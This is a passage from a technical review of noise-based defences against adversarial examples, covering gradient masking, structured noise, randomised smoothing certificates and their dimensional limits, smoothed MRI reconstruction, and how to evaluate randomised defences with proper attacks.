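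Kannan and colleagues reported that the adversarial version raised ImageNet accuracy under projected gradient ascent from 1.5 to 27.9 per cent. They also found the clean version competitive with adversarial training on two datasets. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) recounts that clean pairing began as a way to measure how much pairing contributed without adversarial training. Its unexpected success led to an even simpler method, logit squeezing, which only penalises large scores.

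This success should have raised suspicion, because a smaller penalty doesn't necessarily mean a larger D. Pairing an image of a cat with one of a lorry encourages the network to give all images similar scores, which it can do by making every score smaller. As noted earlier, shrinking all the scores in proportion doesn't move any decision boundary.

Two re-evaluations in the same year found that much of the apparent robustness came from weak attacks and gradient masking. Engstrom and colleagues examined adversarial logit pairing. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) found that clean pairing and squeezing made adversarial perturbations harder to find without making the networks truly robust. Adversarial pairing gave some protection, but much less than Kannan and colleagues had claimed.

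Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients fail to guide an attack, which makes the model look robust when it is not. A simple way to produce it is to multiply all of a classifier's scores by 1,000. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one scores 5 higher. The wrong class then has a probability of about 0.7 per cent, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is small but usable. The multiplication raises the difference to 5,000 and lowers the probability to e⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, which a computer rounds to zero. The gradient is then exactly zero and gives the attack no direction, although D has not changed. An attack that uses differences between scores, like the one by Carlini and Wagner, avoids this particular problem.

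Logit pairing masks gradients differently, by making the loss surface irregular, so a short search from a single starting point gets stuck. A search with more steps, more starting points and better step sizes can find errors that the short one misses.

This history is mainly evidence against combining noise training with such a penalty. Noise training alone tends to make a network smoother, which should make gradients more useful to an attack. Ford and colleagues also suggest a quick check for gradient masking, based on whether a defence improves accuracy in Gaussian noise. They tested several ImageNet defences that other researchers had already shown to rely on gradient masking, and none of them improved it. Noise-trained networks pass this check easily because it tests them on the kind of noise they trained with, so passing is no evidence that they are robust to worst-case perturbations.

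A robust network can also fail the check. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network withstands small changes to each pixel, apparently by rounding pixels towards black or white. In Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2 per cent, compared with 96.9 per cent for a standard network.

### Noise with structure inside the network

Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, tested whether noise protects better when its shape matches the effect of an attack. They used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes, and a small convolutional network. Their method has four steps:

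1. Train the network in the standard way.
2. Attack the training images and record how much each attack changes the activations in the second convolutional layer.
3. Compute the covariance matrix of these changes.
4. Freeze the network up to that layer and retrain the rest on clean images, adding Gaussian noise with this covariance to the layer's activations.

They compared the full covariance matrix with two simpler choices. One kept the variance of each activation but ignored correlations, and the other was isotropic. All three had the same average variance. The table gives accuracy under four attacks that could change each pixel by at most ε = 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. AutoPGD is a version of projected gradient ascent that adjusts its own step size, and the Square attack uses random search without gradients.

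| Attack | Full covariance | Variances only | Isotropic | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Projected gradient ascent | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| FGSM | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Square | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.06 |

The structure of the noise made a large difference here, as one would expect from the linear theory, but the advantage depended on the layer. When the noise was added after the first convolutional layer instead, accuracy under AutoPGD with ε = 0.1 was 0.49 with the full covariance, 0.50 with isotropic noise and 0.56 with variances only.

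The isotropic noise in the table is added inside the network, unlike jittering, which adds noise to the input. Preble and colleagues separately compared their method with Gaussian noise on the input images. For weak and moderate attacks, input noise generally protected at least as well, and input noise with σ = 0.45 was comparable to the structured noise. The full covariance was better only against strong attacks. Combining it with input noise of σ = 0.25 worked better than either method alone, particularly against strong attacks.

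Estimating the noise covariance from images with added Gaussian noise, instead of from attacked images, produced networks that were about as robust. Under AutoPGD, their accuracy was 0.69 compared with 0.72 at ε = 0.04, and 0.33 compared with 0.25 at ε = 0.18. This is probably because Gaussian noise affects the early layers most in the directions that an adversary tends to use. If J is the Jacobian of the first layers, weak input noise w with covariance σ²I changes their activations by Jw, which has covariance σ²JJᵀ. The noise in the activations is therefore strongest in the directions that these layers amplify most.

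Adversarial training remained clearly better. Under projected gradient ascent with ε = 0.1, it gave an accuracy of 0.74, compared with 0.57 for the full covariance.

The noise also stayed on at prediction time, both inside the network and in the comparison with input noise, so these numbers don't measure jittering. Noise at prediction time also makes each gradient random, so a strong attack should average the gradient over many draws. Preble and colleagues do not describe doing this, so their networks may be less robust than the table suggests. However, the gradient attacks did more damage than the Square attack in every noisy network, which is evidence against severe gradient masking.

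### Robustness to random noise only

Researchers also use "robustness" for accuracy on images corrupted at random rather than by an adversary. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18, a standard network, on CIFAR-10 with between 0 and 100 per cent of the training images corrupted. The corruptions were Gaussian noise, blur and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels fully dark or fully bright. They repeated each experiment ten times.

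Corrupting a small share of the training images was enough to raise accuracy on test images corrupted in the same way. When every test image had the strongest salt-and-pepper noise, a network trained on clean images was about 25 per cent accurate. Adding the same noise to 10 to 20 per cent of the training images raised this to about 91 per cent and reduced accuracy on clean images only slightly. With the strongest blur, accuracy rose from about 20 to over 80 per cent.

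This result is useful for a camera with a faulty sensor, but it doesn't measure safety against an adversary, because the study ran no attacks and used the same corruption in training and testing. By the √n relation, a network can handle random noise with a norm dozens of times larger than that of the perturbation that would fool it.

The flat-boundary formula can't fill the gap either, because it requires each image's error rate over many draws of Gaussian noise, but the study reports average accuracy over the whole test set. An average of 91 per cent could mean that 9 per cent of images always fail and the rest never do, or that every image fails 9 per cent of the time. In the second case, with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1 and a flat boundary, every image would have an error within a distance of 0.13.

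### What an evaluation has to include

To credit noise training with worst-case robustness, an evaluation needs at least the following:

1. A stated norm, budget and pixel scale, with results for several budgets. An ℓ2 budget of 0.15 and one of 0.5 can lead to opposite conclusions about the same network.
2. An attack on the noise-trained network itself. Carlini and Wagner recommend attacks that use full knowledge of the network and adapt to the defence. Perturbations transferred from another network are not enough.
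3. A thorough search. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* advises testing many settings of projected gradient ascent and using many random restarts.
4. More than one kind of attack, including one that uses no gradients. AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, combines two versions of AutoPGD with the Square attack and a search for the shortest perturbation. It is a good minimum, but it doesn't replace an attack designed for the particular defence.
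5. Signs that the attack works. Accuracy should fall to zero as the budget grows, and an attack with access to gradients should do at least as much damage as one without.
6. A comparison with multi-step adversarial training, using the same architecture, norm and budget. Single-step training is too weak a baseline.
7. Several noise levels, with the choice made on validation data, and the accuracy on clean images for each method. A single level may be too weak to help or strong enough to ruin accuracy.
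8. For networks that also use noise at prediction time, gradients averaged over many draws.

None of the classifier studies above meets all eight conditions, but they agree on the direction and rough size of the effect. Their most likely flaw is that their attacks are too weak, which would make noise training look better than it is. A better evaluation could change how far noise training falls behind adversarial training on a given dataset, but I would be surprised if it put noise training ahead.

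## Adding noise at prediction time, and what can then be guaranteed

Attacks can show that a jittered network is fragile but cannot prove that it is robust, because a better search might still find an error. Randomised smoothing can provide such a proof for classifiers. It builds a new predictor that runs a network on many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common label. This predictor has a guaranteed ℓ2 radius whatever the underlying network. Jittering changes only how a network learns, so a jittered network that sees each test image once, without noise, has no such guarantee.

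Jittering relies on the network to learn the local average of its target, which is hard. Smoothing instead averages the network's outputs over randomly sampled noisy copies of the input.

### The certified radius

Let f be any classifier, and add noise from N(0, σ²I) to an image x. Write p_A for the probability that f returns its most likely label, A, and p_B for the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier g returns A. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g still returns A after any perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

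R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The result also holds with a lower bound in place of p_A and an upper bound in place of p_B. Since p_B is at most 1 − p_A, we can always use the simpler radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, this radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. If we also knew that the runner-up had a probability of 0.02, the full formula would give 0.83.

The proof is short when there are only two labels:

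1. Fix a perturbation e. The smoothed classifier keeps the label A if f returns A on more than half of the noisy copies of x + e.
2. All we know about f is that it returns A on a share p_A of the noisy copies of x. So we look for the classifier that fits this fact and returns A least often around x + e.
3. Moving the centre of the noise from x to x + e makes some points more likely and others less likely. The ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of e, and it grows with that distance. The worst classifier therefore returns the other label at the points furthest along e, so its boundary is flat and perpendicular to e.
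4. This boundary lies at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. Around x + e, the share of copies with label A is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖e‖/σ).
5. That share is above one half exactly when ‖e‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The flat-boundary classifier in step 3 changes its label just beyond R, so p_A and p_B alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. Smoothing a linear classifier changes none of its predictions, and the two-class radius equals the true distance to the boundary.

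The simpler radius equals the flat-boundary formula of Ford and colleagues, with an error rate of 1 − p_A. That formula is only an estimate for the network itself, because it can miss a tiny region of errors, but it is a guarantee for the smoothed classifier, because such a region hardly affects the vote.

The theorem holds however f was trained, but the guarantee is useless if f mislabels most noisy copies. A network trained only on clean images often does, because noisy images are unlike its training data. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the base network by jittering, with σ_w equal to σ. This raises p_A for the correct label and so enlarges the certified radius.

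### Estimating the radius from samples

For a neural network, p_A has no formula, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it as follows:

1. Run the network on 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common label as a guess for A.
2. Run it on 100,000 new copies and count how often it returns A.
3. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound on p_A that is wrong at most 0.1 per cent of the time.
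4. If the bound is above one half, return A with the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

The guarantee for each image therefore has a small chance of being wrong, and the sample size limits the radius. Even if all N copies get the same label, the confidence bound is only 0.001^(1/N), so the largest possible radius is

σΦ⁻¹(0.001^(1/N)).

The largest radius that sampling can certify is 1.5σ with 100 samples, 3.2σ with 10,000, 3.8σ with 100,000 and still only about 4.35σ with a million. A classifier that returned the same label for every input would have an infinite true radius, but sampling could never show this.

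The table gives some of Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated value. A perturbation of length 1 could, for example, change 1,000 pixel values by 8 each on the 0–255 scale.

| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without an attack | Best σ |
|---|---|---|---|
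| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 1.00 |

With noise of σ = 0.25, sampling can certify a radius of at most 0.95, so no image can be certified at a radius of 1. Stronger noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image, so accuracy falls.

Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on one GPU. At that rate, the full validation set's 50,000 images would take over 1,500 GPU hours, a figure that *RRISE* (2026) also gives. Prediction without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but the classifier abstained on 12 per cent of images. An adversary can also make it abstain more often with a perturbation slightly shorter than R, which leaves the vote almost tied.

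### Better base networks and separate denoisers

Adversarial training can prepare the base network better than plain jittering. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) designs an attack on the smoothed classifier and uses it for adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the resulting classifiers had clearly higher certified accuracy than all earlier ones with ℓ2 guarantees. Searching for harmful perturbations during training therefore helps even when the final classifier averages over random noise, but it requires the extra computation that jittering avoids.

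*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) leaves an existing classifier unchanged and trains a denoiser to clean up each noisy copy of the input before the classifier labels it. The certificate remains valid because the theorem allows any base classifier, including a denoiser followed by a network. With full access to the classifier, the method did almost as well as that of Cohen and colleagues, but it did worse with only query access.

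Training such a denoiser on squared error is much the same as jittering, with noisy images as inputs and clean ones as targets. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, contain very good denoisers. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, combined a pretrained diffusion model with a standard classifier, without further training. They certified 71 per cent accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, 14 percentage points above the previous best and 30 above denoised smoothing. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, used a diffusion model as the classifier itself. They certified over 70 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same radius and over 80 per cent at 0.25, without additional data.

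The 71 per cent figure dates from 2022, so it is better read as a lower limit on what is possible than as the current record. More recent work addresses two practical weaknesses of smoothing:

- **Mismatch.** Denoised images differ from the clean images on which the classifier learned. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses this difference, and notes that denoising in several steps is slow and lets errors build up.
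- **Computation.** *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the label probabilities, then calibrates its predictions once so that the radii hold with high probability. Calibration of this kind generally assumes that new images resemble the calibration images, an assumption that the original sampling test doesn't need. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) instead passes the noise through a linear approximation of the network. It reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing at nearly ten times the speed. The approximation needs some care, because the noise vectors are much longer than the certified radius.

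### Why the guarantee is weak for per-pixel budgets

Research on image classifiers often uses an ℓ∞ budget. Since an ℓ∞ limit of δ allows an ℓ2 length of δ√n, an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√n. For an image of 3,072 numbers, an ℓ2 radius of 0.64 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of about 3/255. The common budget of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. To guarantee that radius with σ = 0.5, the base network must mislabel no more than about one noisy copy in 4,000. For an ImageNet image of 224 × 224 pixels, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees robustness only to changes of up to about a third of one grey level in each pixel value.

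A different noise distribution might seem to be the solution, but three papers from 2020 show that it can't remove the effect of dimension. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, give the most explicit limit. They assume that the noise in each coordinate is independent and follows the same symmetric, continuous distribution, with mean zero and variance σ². If p_A is at least one half and p_A + p_B is at most 1, the largest ℓp radius that holds for every base classifier with these probabilities is at most

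σ / (2√2 · n^(1/2 − 1/p)) × (1/√(1 − p_A) + 1/√p_B).

For an ℓ∞ budget, the power of n is √n. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9, p_B = 0.1 and n = 3,072, the limit is 5.1/255, so no such distribution can do twice as well as Gaussian noise.

The proof uses a classifier that looks only at the sum of all n pixel values. An adversary who raises every pixel by δ raises the sum by nδ. Independent noise with standard deviation σ per pixel partly cancels out, so the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only σ√n. A change on the order of σ/√n per pixel is therefore enough to overcome the noise, whatever its distribution.

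Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, drop the assumption of independent coordinates. They prove that any noise distribution that guarantees a fixed ℓ∞ radius for all base classifiers must have a variance that grows in proportion to n in 99 per cent of the pixels. This result shows how fast the noise must grow, but its constants are small, so it sets only a weak minimum on the noise level. For an input of 3,072 numbers, a radius of 8/255 and a gap of 0.8 between the top two probabilities, the bound requires an average noise level of only about 0.03. They conclude that dividing the ℓ2 radius by √n gives close to the best ℓ∞ radius that smoothing can guarantee.

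Higher resolution doesn't always weaken the guarantee because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, larger images of the same scene can tolerate more noise. If an image has four times as many pixels along each side but no new detail, averaging blocks of 16 pixels reduces the noise level to a quarter. The trainer can then use four times the σ, which exactly offsets the fourfold increase in √n. Higher dimension weakens the guarantee more when the label depends on fine detail that averaging would remove.

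All these limits apply to guarantees that use only how often the base classifier returns each label. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) states this condition explicitly for its version of the result. A particular network may be far more robust than can be proved from its label counts. Proving more would require using more information about the network or restricting which networks the guarantee has to cover. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) smooths in lower-dimensional spaces and derives a radius for the full image. But this is also an ℓ2 radius, so converting it to a per-pixel limit still means dividing by √n.

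### Smoothing a reconstruction

A reconstruction has no labels to count, so the natural equivalent of a vote is the average output over many noisy copies of the measurement. For a linear estimator f(y) = Hy, this changes nothing, because the noise has mean zero:

E[H(y + w)] = Hy.

The gains, the standard risk and the robust risk all stay the same. Using a single noisy copy would be worse, since it would add σ²‖H‖_F² to the squared error without reducing any gain. Jittering helps a linear estimator only because this penalty is in the training loss and pushes the gains down. If the trainer averaged the outputs before computing the error, the penalty would disappear and the result would be the standard estimator.

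For a non-linear estimator, smoothing replaces the Jacobian at y with its average over the noisy copies. In one direction, the earlier estimator outputs zero when the measurement is below 0.1 in size and five times the excess otherwise. With σ = 0.1, smoothing lowers its gain at 0.15 from 5 to about 3.5, but raises its gain at 0 from 0 to about 1.6. Far from zero, the gain stays at 5. Smoothing can therefore even out sharp changes in sensitivity, but it can't reduce sensitivity where the network is equally steep everywhere nearby.

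*SMUG* (2023), short for "smoothed unrolling", reports that smoothing an entire MRI reconstruction works poorly and proposes smoothing inside an unrolled network instead. *Robust MRI Reconstruction by Smoothed Unrolling (SMUG)* (Liang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extends this work. In each iteration, its method adds noise to several copies of the current image, runs a denoising network on each and averages the results. It then adjusts the average to match the scanner data more closely. A weighted version learns which denoised copies should count for more.

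The table shows PSNR in decibels for E2E-VarNet, an unrolled network, averaged over 64 test images. The attack could change each value in the scanner data only by a limited amount.

| Method | Clean | Random noise | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 32.83 | 30.15 | 23.78 |
| Smoothing the whole network | 32.58 | 30.67 | 24.56 |
| SMUG | 32.64 | 31.24 | 27.85 |
| Weighted SMUG | 32.78 | 31.43 | 28.26 |

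Smoothing the whole network gained only 0.8 dB under attack, while SMUG gained 4.1 dB and lost just 0.2 dB on clean data. In separate tests on brain scans with another network (MoDL), SMUG was about as robust as adversarial training and more accurate on clean data.

However, SMUG also changes the training. Liang and colleagues first train the denoising network to remove Gaussian noise added to clean images (jittering). They then add a loss that keeps its output stable when its input is noisy. The network with end-to-end smoothing had ordinary training. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the 4.1 dB comes from averaging at prediction time and how much from training with noise. Running the SMUG-trained network once without noise would help separate the two.

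As the smoothing noise increased, the attack changed SMUG's output less and less, but the error against the true image first fell and then rose.

Liang and colleagues also prove that a perturbation can change SMUG's output by at most a constant times the perturbation's length, provided that the denoising network's output is bounded. For the constant to stay bounded as the number of iterations grows, the proof needs

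σ > Mα/√(2π),

where M is twice the largest length of any denoised image. The factor α is 1 if the scanner leaves any direction of the image unmeasured. This is an enormous noise level. An image of 100,000 pixels with a root-mean-square value of 0.25 has a length of about 79, so σ would have to be above 63. The noise level they report for end-to-end smoothing is 0.01. At that level, with eight iterations, the constant in this example would exceed 10³⁰, so the theorem doesn't explain the experimental results.

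The bound on a reconstruction's sensitivity grows with the number of pixels, because the reconstruction's length as a vector does. The classifier guarantee avoids this problem because a probability always lies between 0 and 1, however large the image.

### Attacking a predictor that uses noise

Claims about robustness often rest on accuracy under attack rather than on a certificate, which doesn't depend on any attack. Noise at prediction time can easily make such tests overstate robustness. An attack computed with only one noise draw may fit its perturbation to that draw and fail on the next one. An attack computed without noise may stop just past the decision boundary, where fresh noise pushes the image back across about half the time if the boundary is flat.

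*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over the predictor's randomness. For added noise, each attack step works as follows:

1. Draw many noise vectors and add each one to the current perturbed image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for every copy.
3. Average the gradients, take a step in that direction and project back into the budget.

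The final test must use new noise and, if the predictor averages its outputs, enough draws to estimate the average well. For the defence studied in *Stochastic Security* (2020), 150 draws were enough.

*On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) tested random input changes on a network that labels every pixel of an image. The changes seemed to help at first, but gave no extra robustness once the attack averaged over ten random draws of them.

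*Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) found a similar problem with AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a stronger attack reduced the accuracy of a randomised defence from 89 to 6 per cent. AutoAttack's setting for random models, which averages over 20 draws, left accuracy above 83 per cent. Passing AutoAttack is therefore weak evidence that a predictor that uses noise is robust.

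Randomness can also help an adversary who can try repeatedly, as *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) shows. If an attack succeeds on 10 per cent of independent noise draws, the chance of at least one success in 20 tries is 88 per cent. Taking a vote over many draws largely prevents this, because the result hardly changes from one query to the next.

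In *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (December 2025), Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues combined adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1 on some of the training images. They also added noise of the same strength to the attacked test images to disrupt the adversary's perturbation. They describe no averaging over the noise in either the attack or the prediction, so the method is not randomised smoothing and has no certificate.

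Several of their results suggest the attacks did not work properly. The main network was 78.65 per cent accurate on clean images, but 81 per cent accurate under the Carlini and Wagner attack and 83 per cent under DeepFool, which looks for the nearest decision boundary. An adversary can always leave an image unchanged, so a working attack should never raise accuracy on the same images. They set DeepFool to stop almost exactly at the boundary, where added noise is most likely to restore the correct label.

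In another experiment, ten simulated clients trained a shared network on separate parts of the data. Its accuracy was 66 per cent on clean images, 52 per cent under single-step FGSM and 77 per cent under seven-step projected gradient ascent. With the same budget, the seven-step attack should lower accuracy at least as much as the single-step one. The round figures for the stronger attacks may come from a smaller set of test images, but Dang and colleagues don't say so.

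The benefit of the noise is also smaller than the main result suggests. With the same learning-rate schedule, adding noise in both training and testing raised accuracy under FGSM from 47.05 to 55.95 per cent. The higher figure of 65.41 per cent also involved a different schedule. The 8.9-point gain combines the effects of noise in training and at prediction time, and it was measured with an attack that didn't account for the noise at prediction time. Testing the noise-trained network without added noise would show how much of the gain comes from training, and testing the noisy predictor with a multi-step attack that averages over the noise would show how much remains under a stronger attack.
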